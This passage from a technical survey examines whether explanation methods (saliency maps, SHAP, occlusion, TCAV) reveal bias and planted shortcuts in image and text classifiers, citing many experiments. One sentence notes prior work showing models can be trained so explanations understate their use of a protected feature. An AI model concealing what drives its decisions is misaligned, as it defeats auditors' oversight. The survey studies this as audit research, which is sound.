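The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without explanations, the median rating of a classifier that relied on a planted signal was 4. With maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned people about such signals. The only group to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, had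 received both a warning and explanations from TCAV, a method that tests a model's response to a concept chosen by the user.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a milder conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals. It also used models with and without a planted signal. A measurable difference between their explanations is encouraging, but it mainly helps someone who already has a model without the signal.

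Newer demonstrations give conflicting results when the planted feature is missing from the image. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a white 5-by-5-pixel marker to the corner of every training image of a car, but to none of the cat images. On test images with the marker, the strongest point is in that corner in 96% of plain saliency maps and 100% of Grad-CAM maps. On images without it, the strongest point is still in that corner in 92% of Grad-CAM maps, but in only 56% of plain maps.

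In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), by contrast, Grad-CAM did not reveal the planted feature. The researchers put a red square on training images of sheep, and the network then mistook a sheep without the square for a cow. Grad-CAM mainly marked the sheep. The square showed up only when the researchers made maps of the training images that had most influenced the decision. This is a single illustrated case, while the textbook reports rates over a set of test images, so Grad-CAM may fail less often than this example suggests.

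### Visible features attract attribution

The normal networks' maps marked the hospital tag although those networks did not rely on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each, under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the label. In the third, no training image had it.

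The networks trained under the 80/20 condition did use the watermark. Given a random dog and a random cat, they scored the dog as more dog-like 92% of the time, but this fell to 79% on images where the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained with the watermark evenly distributed between the classes reached 89% on the same images.

The attributions barely reflected this difference. With all five methods and under all three training conditions, pixels in the watermark's area scored about twice the image average if the test image had a watermark, and about the average if it did not. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's relative score, while whether it had been informative or evenly distributed in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which uses no trained network, gave similar results.

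These figures do not prove that the attributions were false, because a feature can affect a network's output without being informative about the label. The networks trained without watermarks scored 87% instead of 90% when some test images had one, so the watermark evidently had some effect on them.

In a further experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the coding of the colours, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright, and trained the networks again. The pictures contained the same information and accuracy was about the same. Yet integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation generally gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present. For integrated gradients, the reason may be that the formula multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, reversing the coding puts bright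 pixels, which had been far from the baseline, close to it.

Clark and colleagues found a similar result for lightness in networks that sorted animals from vehicles. They darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles, and the networks came to rely heavily on lightness. Most methods assigned lightness more importance in light images and less in dark ones, regardless of what the network had learned. Only deconvolution, an older relative of the gradient method, behaved as a correct method should, assigning lightness extra importance in both dark and light images, but only for networks that had learned to use it.

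The experiments used one type of network and the methods' default settings, so other combinations could do better. The results also raise doubts about earlier successes with planted features. Researchers tend to plant things that stand out, and a method that favours conspicuous parts of an image would appear to find them. In an audit, such a method could highlight bright earrings that the model ignores and miss dark hair that it uses.

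### Preferences for words and positions

Experiments with planted words have had similarly mixed results. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Because the labels were random, the network could reach its accuracy of over 97% only by using the articles. People often read attention weights as importance scores, but the articles received 8.6% of the network's total attention weight, little more than their 7.9% share of the words.

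Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did much better. Nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review indicated the label, the models missed some of those and selected some from the other half.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, instead used data with no useful features. They put 20 words or punctuation marks in random order in each sequence, assigned random labels, and trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, from ten random starting points each. Because nothing in the data predicts the label, the item with the highest saliency score should be in each position about equally often over 1,000 test sequences.

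The saliency scores were not spread evenly. The researchers measured the unevenness on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is an even spread. For sequences of full stops and commas, the gradient method scored 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, where it gave much more weight to the start of the text. LIME scored 0.23 with BERT and 0.07 with ModernBERT. Some methods also gave more weight to particular items. For sequences of different punctuation marks, the gradient method scored 0.56 on this measure with ModernBERT.

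The six methods differed in this kind of preference even though they explained the same models, so Kamp and colleagues infer that the methods add biases of their own. A language model may react more strongly to the first word even if it has learned nothing useful, but a preference that came from the model should have appeared in all six methods. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores were close to zero for every method and did not show that the gradient method was the most biased.

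They repeated the test on recognising statements about causes, a task the models had learned almost perfectly. Each text had three sentences and appeared in all six possible orders, so each sentence came first, second and third equally often. The preferences were mostly weaker here, though explanations of BERT still leaned towards the last sentence.

Kamp and colleagues looked only at the top-scoring item in each text. They expect methods to disagree more about weaker signals, but leave testing this to future work. A single "she" in a job application would usually be a weak signal, and a method's tendency to give opening words higher scores could be enough to lower its rank.

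### Planting features of different strengths

In most of these experiments, researchers planted one feature strong enough to decide the label. The results show that a map can miss even the main reason for a decision, but not how quickly detection gets worse as a feature weakens. A few studies have varied the feature's strength.

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) trained ten networks to recognise ten kinds of scene. For the first network, they pasted a dog into every picture of a bamboo forest and into no other scene. For the second, they pasted it into two kinds of scene, and so on up to all ten, where the dog didn't help identify the scene. They measured each network's reliance on the dog by how much its accuracy on bamboo forests fell when they removed the dog. Grad-CAM and TCAV scores closely followed this drop across the networks,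 while those of the other methods changed much less.

Zhou and colleagues object that a network could always classify such pictures from the background alone. This objection largely fails for the first six networks, whose accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points when the dog was removed. The other four lost at most 2 points, so the test compared networks that used the dog a lot with networks that hardly used it, with none in between. Yang and Kim were also studying false positives (high scores for an unimportant dog) rather than missed features.

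Zhou and colleagues' own graded test used 120 networks. They raised *r* from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, until the bird was as informative as the artefact. They applied Shapley values to the network's accuracy to calculate the artefact's share of the credit. If *r* is 0.8, for example, the artefact alone raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, and adding it to the bird raises accuracy from at most 80% to 100%. The average gain is at least 35 points out of a total of 50, so the artefact's share is at least 70%. In general, its share for a perfect classifier is at least 1.5 − *r*.

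For watermarks, SHAP's share fell clearly as *r* rose. The gradient method stayed in the expected range only for images that had the watermark, and neither method showed the trend for other artefacts. Even at *r* = 1.0, the formula gives the artefact at least half of the credit, so the test covers no minor features, only those ranging from equally important to all-important.

Two newer studies vary how common the planted feature is. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, a planted red square got more attribution in maps of the training images as the network relied on it more. *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a shortcut at 11 rates from 0% to 100% and tracks the scores of the real concepts in the image. These scores should fall as the network stops using those concepts. On celebrity portraits, one existing method's scores rose instead, with a correlation of −0.84 between the scores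 and the network's accuracy on clean images. Neither result shows how often a map of an ordinary decision would reveal a weak shortcut.

A feature can also be minor because it is rare. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises maps across a whole dataset and detects shortcuts that appear in only a small fraction of the images. This is useful, but a model can also penalise all women slightly, which is a different problem from a rare watermark that may decide the label of every image that has it.

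Tables of numbers make it easier to plant several features at once. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended the FunnyBirds approach to silhouettes, time series and tables. In the table, a network learns whether this sum of three features, each between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.6:

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)$$

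They define a feature's true importance as the change in the network's output when that feature falls by one hundredth. A similarity score then compares each method's shares with the true shares by taking the smaller of the two for each feature and adding them up, so a perfect match scores 1:

| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 |
| LORE | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 |
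| DeepLIFT | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.56 |

The gradient method performs best largely because it measures importance almost exactly as defined here, while integrated gradients and SHAP measure it relative to a baseline. *XAI-Units* (2025), which tests methods on models with known formulas, also calculates the correct scores relative to a baseline, which should suit integrated gradients and SHAP better.

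A method can also get a high similarity score while leaving out the weakest feature. If the true shares are proportional to the weights, at 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, a method that gave the first two features 2/3 and 1/3 and the third nothing would score 0.86, higher than every method in the table except the gradient. The results were much worse on silhouettes, where no method averaged above 0.38, but these averages do not show whether the methods missed weak parts or strong ones.

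*AGOP-IxG* (2026) includes a dataset with five informative features among 15 columns of noise. The informative features' weights range in size from 0.5 to 2.0, so the smallest possible weight is a quarter of the largest. In the loan example, the man's sex contributed only a tenth as much as his income.

A short calculation shows how strong the planted features in image studies usually are. Suppose researchers put a marker at random on a share *p* of one class and 1 − *p* of the other. If a model learns these proportions exactly, adding the marker to an image raises the logit by 2 ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

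| Marker in one class | Marker in the other | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | no upper limit |
| 80% | 20% | 2.8 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.8 |
| 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.2 |

By this measure, the watermark in Clark and colleagues' 80/20 condition mattered about 14 times as much as sex did in the lender's model. The artefacts that Zhou and colleagues planted belong in the top row.

The bottom row describes the experiment that a bias audit needs. A real network might rely on the marker more or less than the proportions imply, so the researchers would first need to measure its effect by adding and removing it. They could then ask people who do not know about the marker to inspect the maps, and count how many notice it. Repeating this at several strengths would show the smallest effect that a given method and display can reliably reveal.

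## Studies that compare explanations with measured bias

Planted markers, such as watermarks, let researchers control what a model relies on, but they are poor substitutes for a person's sex or race. Other studies measure the bias of a classifier of people, or of text about people, directly and check whether the explanations agree with that measurement. They usually measure bias as a difference in error rates between groups or with a counterfactual test.

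### Doctors and nurses at five sex ratios

Tong and Kagal made an early comparison of this kind in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*. They downloaded 1,600 photographs of doctors and nurses, balanced by sex and skin colour, and used them to train five copies of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. The first copy was trained on only male doctors and female nurses. The ratio then changed in steps until the fifth copy, which was trained on only female doctors and male nurses.

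The researchers knew everyone's sex, so they could measure each model's unfairness as the average difference in accuracy between men and women in the same job. The first model recognised 81.0% of male doctors but only 62.8% of female doctors, and 77.5% of female nurses but only 57.0% of male nurses. These gaps average 19.4 percentage points.

They then examined 200 Grad-CAM maps for each model, 50 for each combination of sex and job. A map counted as showing bias if the highlighted area significantly overlapped the face, head, hair or headwear typical of one sex. Hijabs counted, but surgical caps did not, because both men and women wear them.

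| Male to female doctors in training (reversed for nurses) | Measured unfairness (points) | Maps showing bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 19.4 | 19% |
| 3:1 | 3.7 | 20% |
| 1:1 | 2.0 | 16% |
| 1:3 | 9.2 | 18% |
| 0:1 | 25.9 | 19% |

The share of maps showing bias hardly changed, although the least fair model was far more biased than the fairest. With 200 maps, chance can easily shift a share of 18% by 5 points in either direction, so the differences between the five shares could be due to chance. The figure of 2.0 for the balanced model may be an error, since the accuracies used to calculate it give 4.0, but the pattern is the same with either figure.

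An auditor who had maps from only one of these models could not have told whether that model was the fairest or the least fair. Even the balanced model produced 32 maps that showed bias. Tong and Kagal take this to mean that features such as the face always contribute something, and point out that nobody can correct for this contribution without an unbiased model for comparison. Faces may also receive attribution simply because they stand out, as the watermarks did in Clark and colleagues' experiments.

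Combining the maps with the model's mistakes worked better. Among the first model's maps that showed bias, the prediction was wrong for 7 of 8 female doctors but 3 of 10 male doctors. Averaged over doctors and nurses, the difference in error rate was 60 percentage points for the first model and 11 for the balanced one. But an auditor needs to know each person's sex and real job to calculate this difference, and with that information they can compare the model's accuracy for men and women directly, without the maps.

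Tong and Kagal's test of a second bias is the most relevant to weaker features. They trained one model on photographs of basketball and volleyball players in which the basketball players were disproportionately men and, to the same degree, disproportionately dressed in red. Most of the maps marked the jersey and shorts. This was partly correct, because jersey colour caused the larger gap in accuracy, but it made the effect of sex difficult to estimate. Most people would also see nothing suspicious in a map that marks a basketball player's jersey.

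TCAV, which works from example images of a concept, distinguished the balanced model from the others but did not show how biased the others were. The average difference between its scores for "man" and "woman" was 6.5 points for the balanced model. It was 37.5 points for the model with a measured unfairness of 3.7, higher than the 34.5 for the least fair model. The example images also introduced bias because most of the people in them were white, so the scores for sex partly measured race.

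Tong and Kagal concluded that explanations "could only detect very strong biases". Their evidence supports this for the maps they made, but the study was small, the network was already old, and only one model had two biases. They also judged each map by hand and recorded it as a yes or a no. A numerical comparison would have kept information about how strongly each map marked the face.

### Saliency inside a known region

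Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, made such a numerical comparison. They trained ResNet-50 to recognise smiles in celebrity portraits. By leaving out some of the portraits, they created a correlation between smiling and wearing a necktie, which in this dataset is a strong proxy for being a man. They then drew a rectangle where the necktie usually is and calculated the share of each map's total score that fell inside it:

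$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{sum of the scores inside the rectangle}}{\text{sum of all the scores in the map}}$$

They repeated the measurement after applying several debiasing methods. To measure fairness, they compared how often the network detected real smiles, and how often it detected smiles that weren't there, in people with and without neckties. The unfairness score was the larger of the two differences between the groups.

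Most methods reduced the unfairness score, and those that changed the network itself also tended to move saliency out of the rectangle. Conversely, two methods that aim only to remove a chosen concept, in this case neckties, from the network's internal representation also made the errors more equal, but they reduced accuracy somewhat. The results were similar for hats and for two saliency methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer.

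The drop in saliency was a poor guide to the drop in bias. In maps averaged over 128 portraits, one concept-removal method removed almost all the saliency from the rectangle for three of the four combinations of necktie and smile. The method with the best fairness score, which trains the network directly for fairness, left the overall pattern of the averaged maps largely unchanged. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) later summarized the results by saying that most of the methods eliminated the undesirable focus on biases. This is a stronger claim than the original description, which calls some of the reductions modest.

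One debiasing method did not change the saliency maps because it adjusts only the cut-off above which the system reports a smile. The maps explain the score, which stays the same. Similarly, moving the cut-off for the lender's model changes the ratio of women's to men's approval rates from 0.84 to 0.69 without changing any attributions, so no map of the score could show the difference.

These results are more encouraging than Tong and Kagal's, but Sztukiewicz and colleagues knew where to draw the rectangle and had the original network's maps for comparison. They also measured fairness between people with and without neckties, so a network could score well on their test and still use hair or make-up to treat men and women differently.

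### Similar maps with unequal errors, and the reverse

A model can perform worse for one group than another even when its saliency maps for the two groups look alike. In *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy in eye photographs. The network detected 77% of cases among patients of Indian origin but 54% among white patients. They averaged the saliency maps for each of five ethnic groups and compared the averages on a scale where 1 means identical. With one saliency method, each group's average similarity to the others was between 0.89 and 0.92, and with another it was between 0.85 and 0.88.

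Djoumessi and Berens infer that the network uses broadly similar visual evidence for all the groups. Their maps are not enough to establish this, because they cover only correctly classified photographs and leave out the missed cases that make up the 23-point gap. Averaging also hides differences. With the first method, the similarity between an individual map and its own group's average was only about 0.55, so the group averages resembled one another far more than they resembled the maps they came from. Each map also had 16 by 16 cells, which is too coarse to show many small signs of the disease.

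Conversely, average outputs can be equal even when the model treats the groups differently. Suppose that among people who repay their loans, women have less debt than men, which raises women's average logit by 0.2, and the lender's penalty lowers it by 0.2. If incomes are the same, the average scores are equal, so comparing outputs shows no difference, but comparing attributions shows two differences of 0.2 in opposite directions.

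Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, prove that this is possible whenever a network's last step is a weighted sum. Each internal feature then contributes its weight times its value, and the gap in average output is the sum of the gaps in average contribution:

$$\text{output gap}=\sum_k \text{gap}_k\qquad\text{so}\qquad|\text{output gap}|\le\sum_k|\text{gap}_k|$$

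To calculate their cancellation ratio, they divide the left side of the inequality by the right and subtract the result from one. The ratio is 1 in the loan example, where the gaps cancel completely. They also trained networks to diagnose skin lesions and glaucoma with similar outputs across groups defined by sex or race. In these networks the ratio was between 0.63 and 0.83, so most of the differences in contribution did not show up in the outputs.

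Adding a penalty on the hidden differences reduced the ratio to between 0.29 and 0.46. It also reduced the remaining gap in error rates by 9% to 39%, with almost no change in accuracy. Part of that improvement may come from the search for settings, because Özbulak and colleagues tried 25 settings for each combined method and only 5 for each original one, then compared the best results on the test data. The attributions in this study belong to features inside the network, so nobody could see them on a map of the image. Still, the study shows that attributions added up by group can contain information that outputs lack.

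### Identity words in hate-speech classifiers

The most detailed comparison is *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), in which Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues studied classifiers that label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for the task and gave written instructions to three newer ones from the Llama and Qwen families. Each comment mentioned a group by race (Black or white), sex or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish).

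They measured bias with a counterfactual test on every comment, replacing the words for one group with words for another:

$$\text{unfairness}=\left|f(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g'}f\big(x^{(g')}\big)\right|$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the probability of the label the model chose, *x*^(g′) is the same comment with the group changed to *g′*, and *k* is the number of other groups. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 70% probability of being toxic, and gives the Christian and Jewish versions 60% and 64%. The average of the other two is 62%, so the unfairness is 8 percentage points.

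They then scored each original comment by the attribution with the largest absolute value among its identity words. If an explanation method reveals bias, this score should be high for comments with high unfairness. Wang and colleagues computed the correlation between the score and unfairness for 16 variants of 11 explanation methods.

Several of the variants differ only in how they combine scores. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and gradient methods score every number in the list. Averaging these scores gives one score per word, but positive and negative scores then cancel, so 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1 average about 0.03. The alternative is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, which ignores the signs and gives 0.44 for the same scores.

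The table shows some of the results for race. The last column gives comprehensiveness, the score on a deletion test that masks words. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Correlation with unfairness (BERT) | Correlation with unfairness (Qwen3-4B) | Comprehensiveness (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.2 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.5 |
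| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | not tested | 16.1 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 6.0 |
| Gradient, average | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 |

Occlusion and the L2 variants were the most dependable across models and types of bias. Averaged gradients were nearly useless, although they come from the same calculation as the L2 scores. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that averaged scores must correctly capture the direction of each word's effect, while L2 scores must capture only its size.

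Occlusion and the measure of unfairness are almost the same experiment, which makes occlusion's success less surprising. Occlusion removes a word, the measure replaces it, and both record how the output changes. The gradient results are better evidence that an explanation can reveal bias without closely resembling the test, though even the best correlation for Qwen3-4B is modest.

When Wang and colleagues looked only at the scores of the pronouns "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", they detected bias almost as well as with their full list of 222 words for each sex. The results were similar on a second collection of comments. Occlusion and L2 scores could again identify biased predictions when two of the newer language models classified the sentiment of tweets.

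### Why faithfulness scores did not identify the best methods

In this study, an auditor looking for bias would have been wrong to choose the explanation method with the highest faithfulness score. DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network's layers, had the highest comprehensiveness for BERT and also the best sufficiency score, but it was worse at revealing bias than plain attention. Occlusion with absolute values had the highest correlation with unfairness, despite having almost the lowest comprehensiveness.

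Wang and colleagues give two reasons why a method's faithfulness score may not reflect how well it detects bias. Faithfulness scores depend on the ranking of every word in the comment, while bias detection depends only on the identity words. The tests also measure different things, since faithfulness tests mask words and bias tests swap them. The first reason matters more for weak features, which deletion and retention tests can barely detect. A method that ranks the insults in a comment perfectly can get an excellent score even if it ranks the word "Muslim" wrongly.

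The reverse doesn't follow either, and a low faithfulness score is no recommendation. Averaged gradients did badly on both measures.

### Finding biased predictions and choosing a fair model

The same scores that identified biased predictions within a model could not reliably identify the fairest model. Wang and colleagues prepared several versions of each language model, some of them debiased, and ranked them by the average attribution of the identity words on a validation set. They compared this ranking with the models' measured unfairness on new comments. As a benchmark, they also ranked the models by their unfairness on the validation set.

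A few explanation methods did well for some types of bias, but none consistently matched the benchmark. For Qwen3-4B, the benchmark ranked the models perfectly. It also often took less computation. Occlusion runs the model once for every word, which took about four seconds per comment with Qwen3-4B, while the benchmark's swap takes only one extra run for each alternative group.

The probable reason is that debiasing changes the scale of the attributions as well as the bias, so scores from different models aren't comparable. If every word scores twice as high in one model as in another, identity words will look twice as important in the first model even if swapping them has the same effect in both. This doesn't matter within a single model, because the same scale applies to every comment.

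After Wang and colleagues used explanations to debias models, occlusion and most L2 scores still detected the remaining biased predictions, but attention became much less reliable. However, earlier work they cite found that developers can train a model so that explanations understate its use of a protected feature.

### Language models as judges

After the language model Qwen3-4B had classified 4,000 comments that mentioned race, Wang and colleagues also asked it whether stereotypes or biases had influenced each prediction. The model's answer was yes for 86 of them. Those 86 had an average unfairness of 0.07 points, compared with 2.6 points for the rest, so the model flagged few predictions, and most of those were not the unfair ones.

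| How predictions were flagged | Flagged | Average unfairness if flagged | If not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B's yes-or-no judgement | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B's yes-or-no judgement | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B picks five influential words, one of them an identity word | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| Top half by the gradient's L2 score | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, did better with the same 4,000 predictions, but it flagged only a tenth of them and missed most of the bias. The half of the comments with the higher gradient scores contained about 98% of the total measured unfairness, which is a far more useful result than one would expect from the correlation of 0.32.

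Some of the gradient's success may come from the model's confidence. If a model gives a comment a 99.9% probability of being toxic, changing any one word usually makes little difference to that probability, so both the unfairness and the gradient of the probability are low. The gradient score for an ordinary word might then separate the comments almost as well. Neither judge is nearly as capable as the strongest language models of late 2026, so the comparison does not show whether those models could recognise their own bias.

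### Why the image and text results can both be right

Tong and Kagal found that explanations could not show how biased a model was, while Wang and colleagues found that explanations could identify biased predictions. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Tong and Kagal were comparing five models with one another, a task at which Wang and colleagues' explanations also did poorly.

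The rest probably comes from how each team read the explanations. Wang and colleagues knew which words to check and used their numerical scores. Even if the word "Muslim" scored only a tenth as much as an insult, they recorded its score and compared it with the scores of identity words in other comments. On a coloured display of the same comment, that word might look unmarked. Tong and Kagal also had a list of suspect features, but recorded only whether the visible highlight overlapped one of them. A person doing an ordinary inspection has neither a list of suspect features nor the numerical scores.

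This is an inference from the two designs, and neither study tested it. The studies also used different models and explanation methods, and a word is a ready-made unit, while signs of sex are spread over many pixels. Sztukiewicz and colleagues' results fit the inference. They used images, but they knew which region to measure and added up its scores, and their measurements changed when the model changed. A direct test would use one set of portraits and maps to compare two groups of auditors, one looking at the pictures and the other given the total score for each part of the face. Wang and colleagues showed explanations to people, but only in a small study of text.

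If the inference is right, saliency scores are most useful to people who already suspect that a particular attribute affects the output. Those people can often run a counterfactual test instead, such as replacing "she" with "he" and checking whether the output changes. Saliency scores still help when the attribute is hard to change. For example, it is hard to produce a realistic photograph of the same person as the other sex, but adding up the scores for the face and hair only requires outlining them.

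*Explanations as Bias Detectors* (Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for tabular data that keeps the attribution scores. It explains every decision about the members of a group, combines the attributions and compares the groups. The result depends on how the auditor combines the attributions. In the lender's model, if half of the applicants are men, SHAP gives sex a score of +0.1 for every man and −0.1 for every woman. The average over all applicants is zero, which wrongly suggests that sex has no effect, but the difference between the two groups' averages is the full 0.2. Papanikou and colleagues also ask what happens after a developer deletes the protected attribute. Comparing attributions before and after the deletion could show whether proxies have taken over its influence.

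### Explanations that fit some groups worse than others

An explanation can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, studied methods that explain a complicated model by fitting a simpler one to it. They measured how well the simple model reproduced the complicated model's outputs (its fidelity) separately for each group in four datasets, which covered income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants.

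The largest differences appeared when LIME explained neural networks. For the income data, its simple models agreed with the network's decisions 21 percentage points more often for one sex than for the other. For the law student data, the racial group with the lowest agreement was 21 points below the average. The gaps for the other two datasets were at most 2.4 points.

The MIT news article *In bias we trust?* (Zewe, 2022) reports that the explanations were often significantly worse for minority groups. According to the paper, the worst-served group was not always the minority. The income data seem to be an example. Agreement for the worse-served sex was only about 7 points below the overall average, while the gap between the sexes was 21 points, so the worse-served sex must have made up about two-thirds of the people.

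Balagopalan and colleagues also prove a result that connects these gaps to bias audits. Compare the approval rates of two groups, first according to the model and then according to its explanation. The difference between the two comparisons is exactly the difference between the explanation's average errors for the groups:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{explanation}}-\text{gap}_{\text{model}}=\text{error}_{\text{men}}-\text{error}_{\text{women}}$$

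Suppose a lender approves 50% of men and 42% of women, and a simplified explanation that ignores sex predicts 46% for both. Its average error is −4 points for men and +4 points for women. If there are equal numbers of each, the errors average to zero, so an auditor who checked only the overall average would not notice that the explanation omits the entire 8-point gap.

In the intensive-care data, LIME and SHAP had larger fidelity gaps when they used fewer features, and SHAP had no gap when it used all of them. This is further evidence against using short explanations in an audit, since leaving features out can reduce fidelity mainly for one group. The effect of using fewer features was less consistent for explanations that imitate the whole model at once.

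Balagopalan and colleagues tried giving more weight to cases where the explanations were wrong, and balancing the groups in the explanations' training data. Both methods reduced some gaps but not others. Explaining fairer models usually reduced gaps too. For the law students, the gap in agreement for a small decision tree fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, though other gaps remained. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), published at about the same time, also examined group differences in the quality of explanations.

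In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) scored explanations of five language models on faithfulness, stability and simplicity. They used three datasets, one of which consisted of pairs of sentences such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence about a man. The scores showed a statistically significant difference between male and female texts in 72% of the 5,040 combinations of model, explanation method, score, dataset and training run. In 55% of all combinations, the difference was at least 0.2 standard deviations, the conventional threshold for a small effect.

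Dhaini and colleagues also trained two of the models from scratch on perfectly balanced sentence pairs. The differences persisted, so they conclude that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the differences. But the way the models did the task could also be a cause. The task was to identify the gender in a sentence, and a model could do this by detecting female words and outputting "male" whenever there are none. Faithful explanations of such a model would differ between male and female sentences. In the main experiments, different explanation methods often favoured the same gender for a given model, which Dhaini and colleagues take as a sign that the model largely determines which gender is favoured.

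Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that researchers should study the fairness of explanations separately from the fairness of predictions. They add that equal attributions for two groups are not enough if one group is less able to understand the explanations or act on them.

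## Medical images and tests on people who use explanations

Neural networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, although radiologists generally cannot, and nobody has isolated the part of the image that makes this possible. An auditor therefore doesn't know which part of the X-ray to check for high scores, whereas they can check the score of an identity word in a comment or add up the scores around a necktie in a portrait.

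### Networks that recognise race

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a network scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays, even when the images came from hospitals that had supplied no training data. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

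The researchers then looked for an explanation by testing what race could be predicted from:

| Information used | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays with brightness clipped to hide bone | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |
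| Chest X-rays with the areas marked by saliency maps covered | at least 0.67 |

They also filtered the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad areas of light and dark and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. The networks could still predict race after a good deal of either kind of filtering. After strong high-pass filtering, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, but the networks still predicted race well. They did better than guessing even on images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels.

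Gichoya and colleagues divided the X-rays into a grid of nine squares to find out where the information was. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases one square alone was almost as good as the whole image. Networks did better with the areas outside the lungs than with the lungs alone, and best with both.

They called the saliency maps "non-contributory" because no region consistently accounted for the predictions. Covering the marked areas lowered the AUC, so much of what the maps marked probably did affect the predictions, although some of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar look of a partly covered X-ray. The AUC stayed at 0.67 or above, so the maps left out areas that also contained usable information about race.

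Gichoya and colleagues concluded that proxies such as body build did not explain their results, but later studies point to confounders. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* predicted race less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, and attributed the accuracy it did achieve to known differences between the patient groups. *RadDiff* (2026) compared chest X-rays of White and Asian patients and concluded that non-biological confounders largely explain how models predict race. Even if so, the ability could still be harmful, because the way a hospital took an image can act as a proxy for race.

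### Why a map cannot mark a diffuse signal

Suppose a network finds equal evidence of a patient's race in each of the nine squares. Each square adds 0.7 to the logit, and a fully covered image has a logit of 0. The whole image then has a logit of 6.3, which is a probability of 99.8%. Common ways of making a map would give these results:

- Occlusion, measured on the probability, gives every square a score of about 0.2 percentage points, because the other eight keep the probability at 99.6%. The nine scores add up to less than 2 points, although covering all nine squares would lower the probability by almost 50.
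- Occlusion, measured on the logit, gives every square its correct score of 0.7. Since the scores are equal, the display colours the whole image evenly.
- A search for the smallest region that keeps the probability above 85% returns three squares. There are 84 sets of three, all equally good, so the choice among them is arbitrary.

An auditor could not tell from any of these maps that the network had recognised the patient's race. A real signal is less evenly spread than this, but it covers thousands of pixels, so each pixel's share is even fainter.

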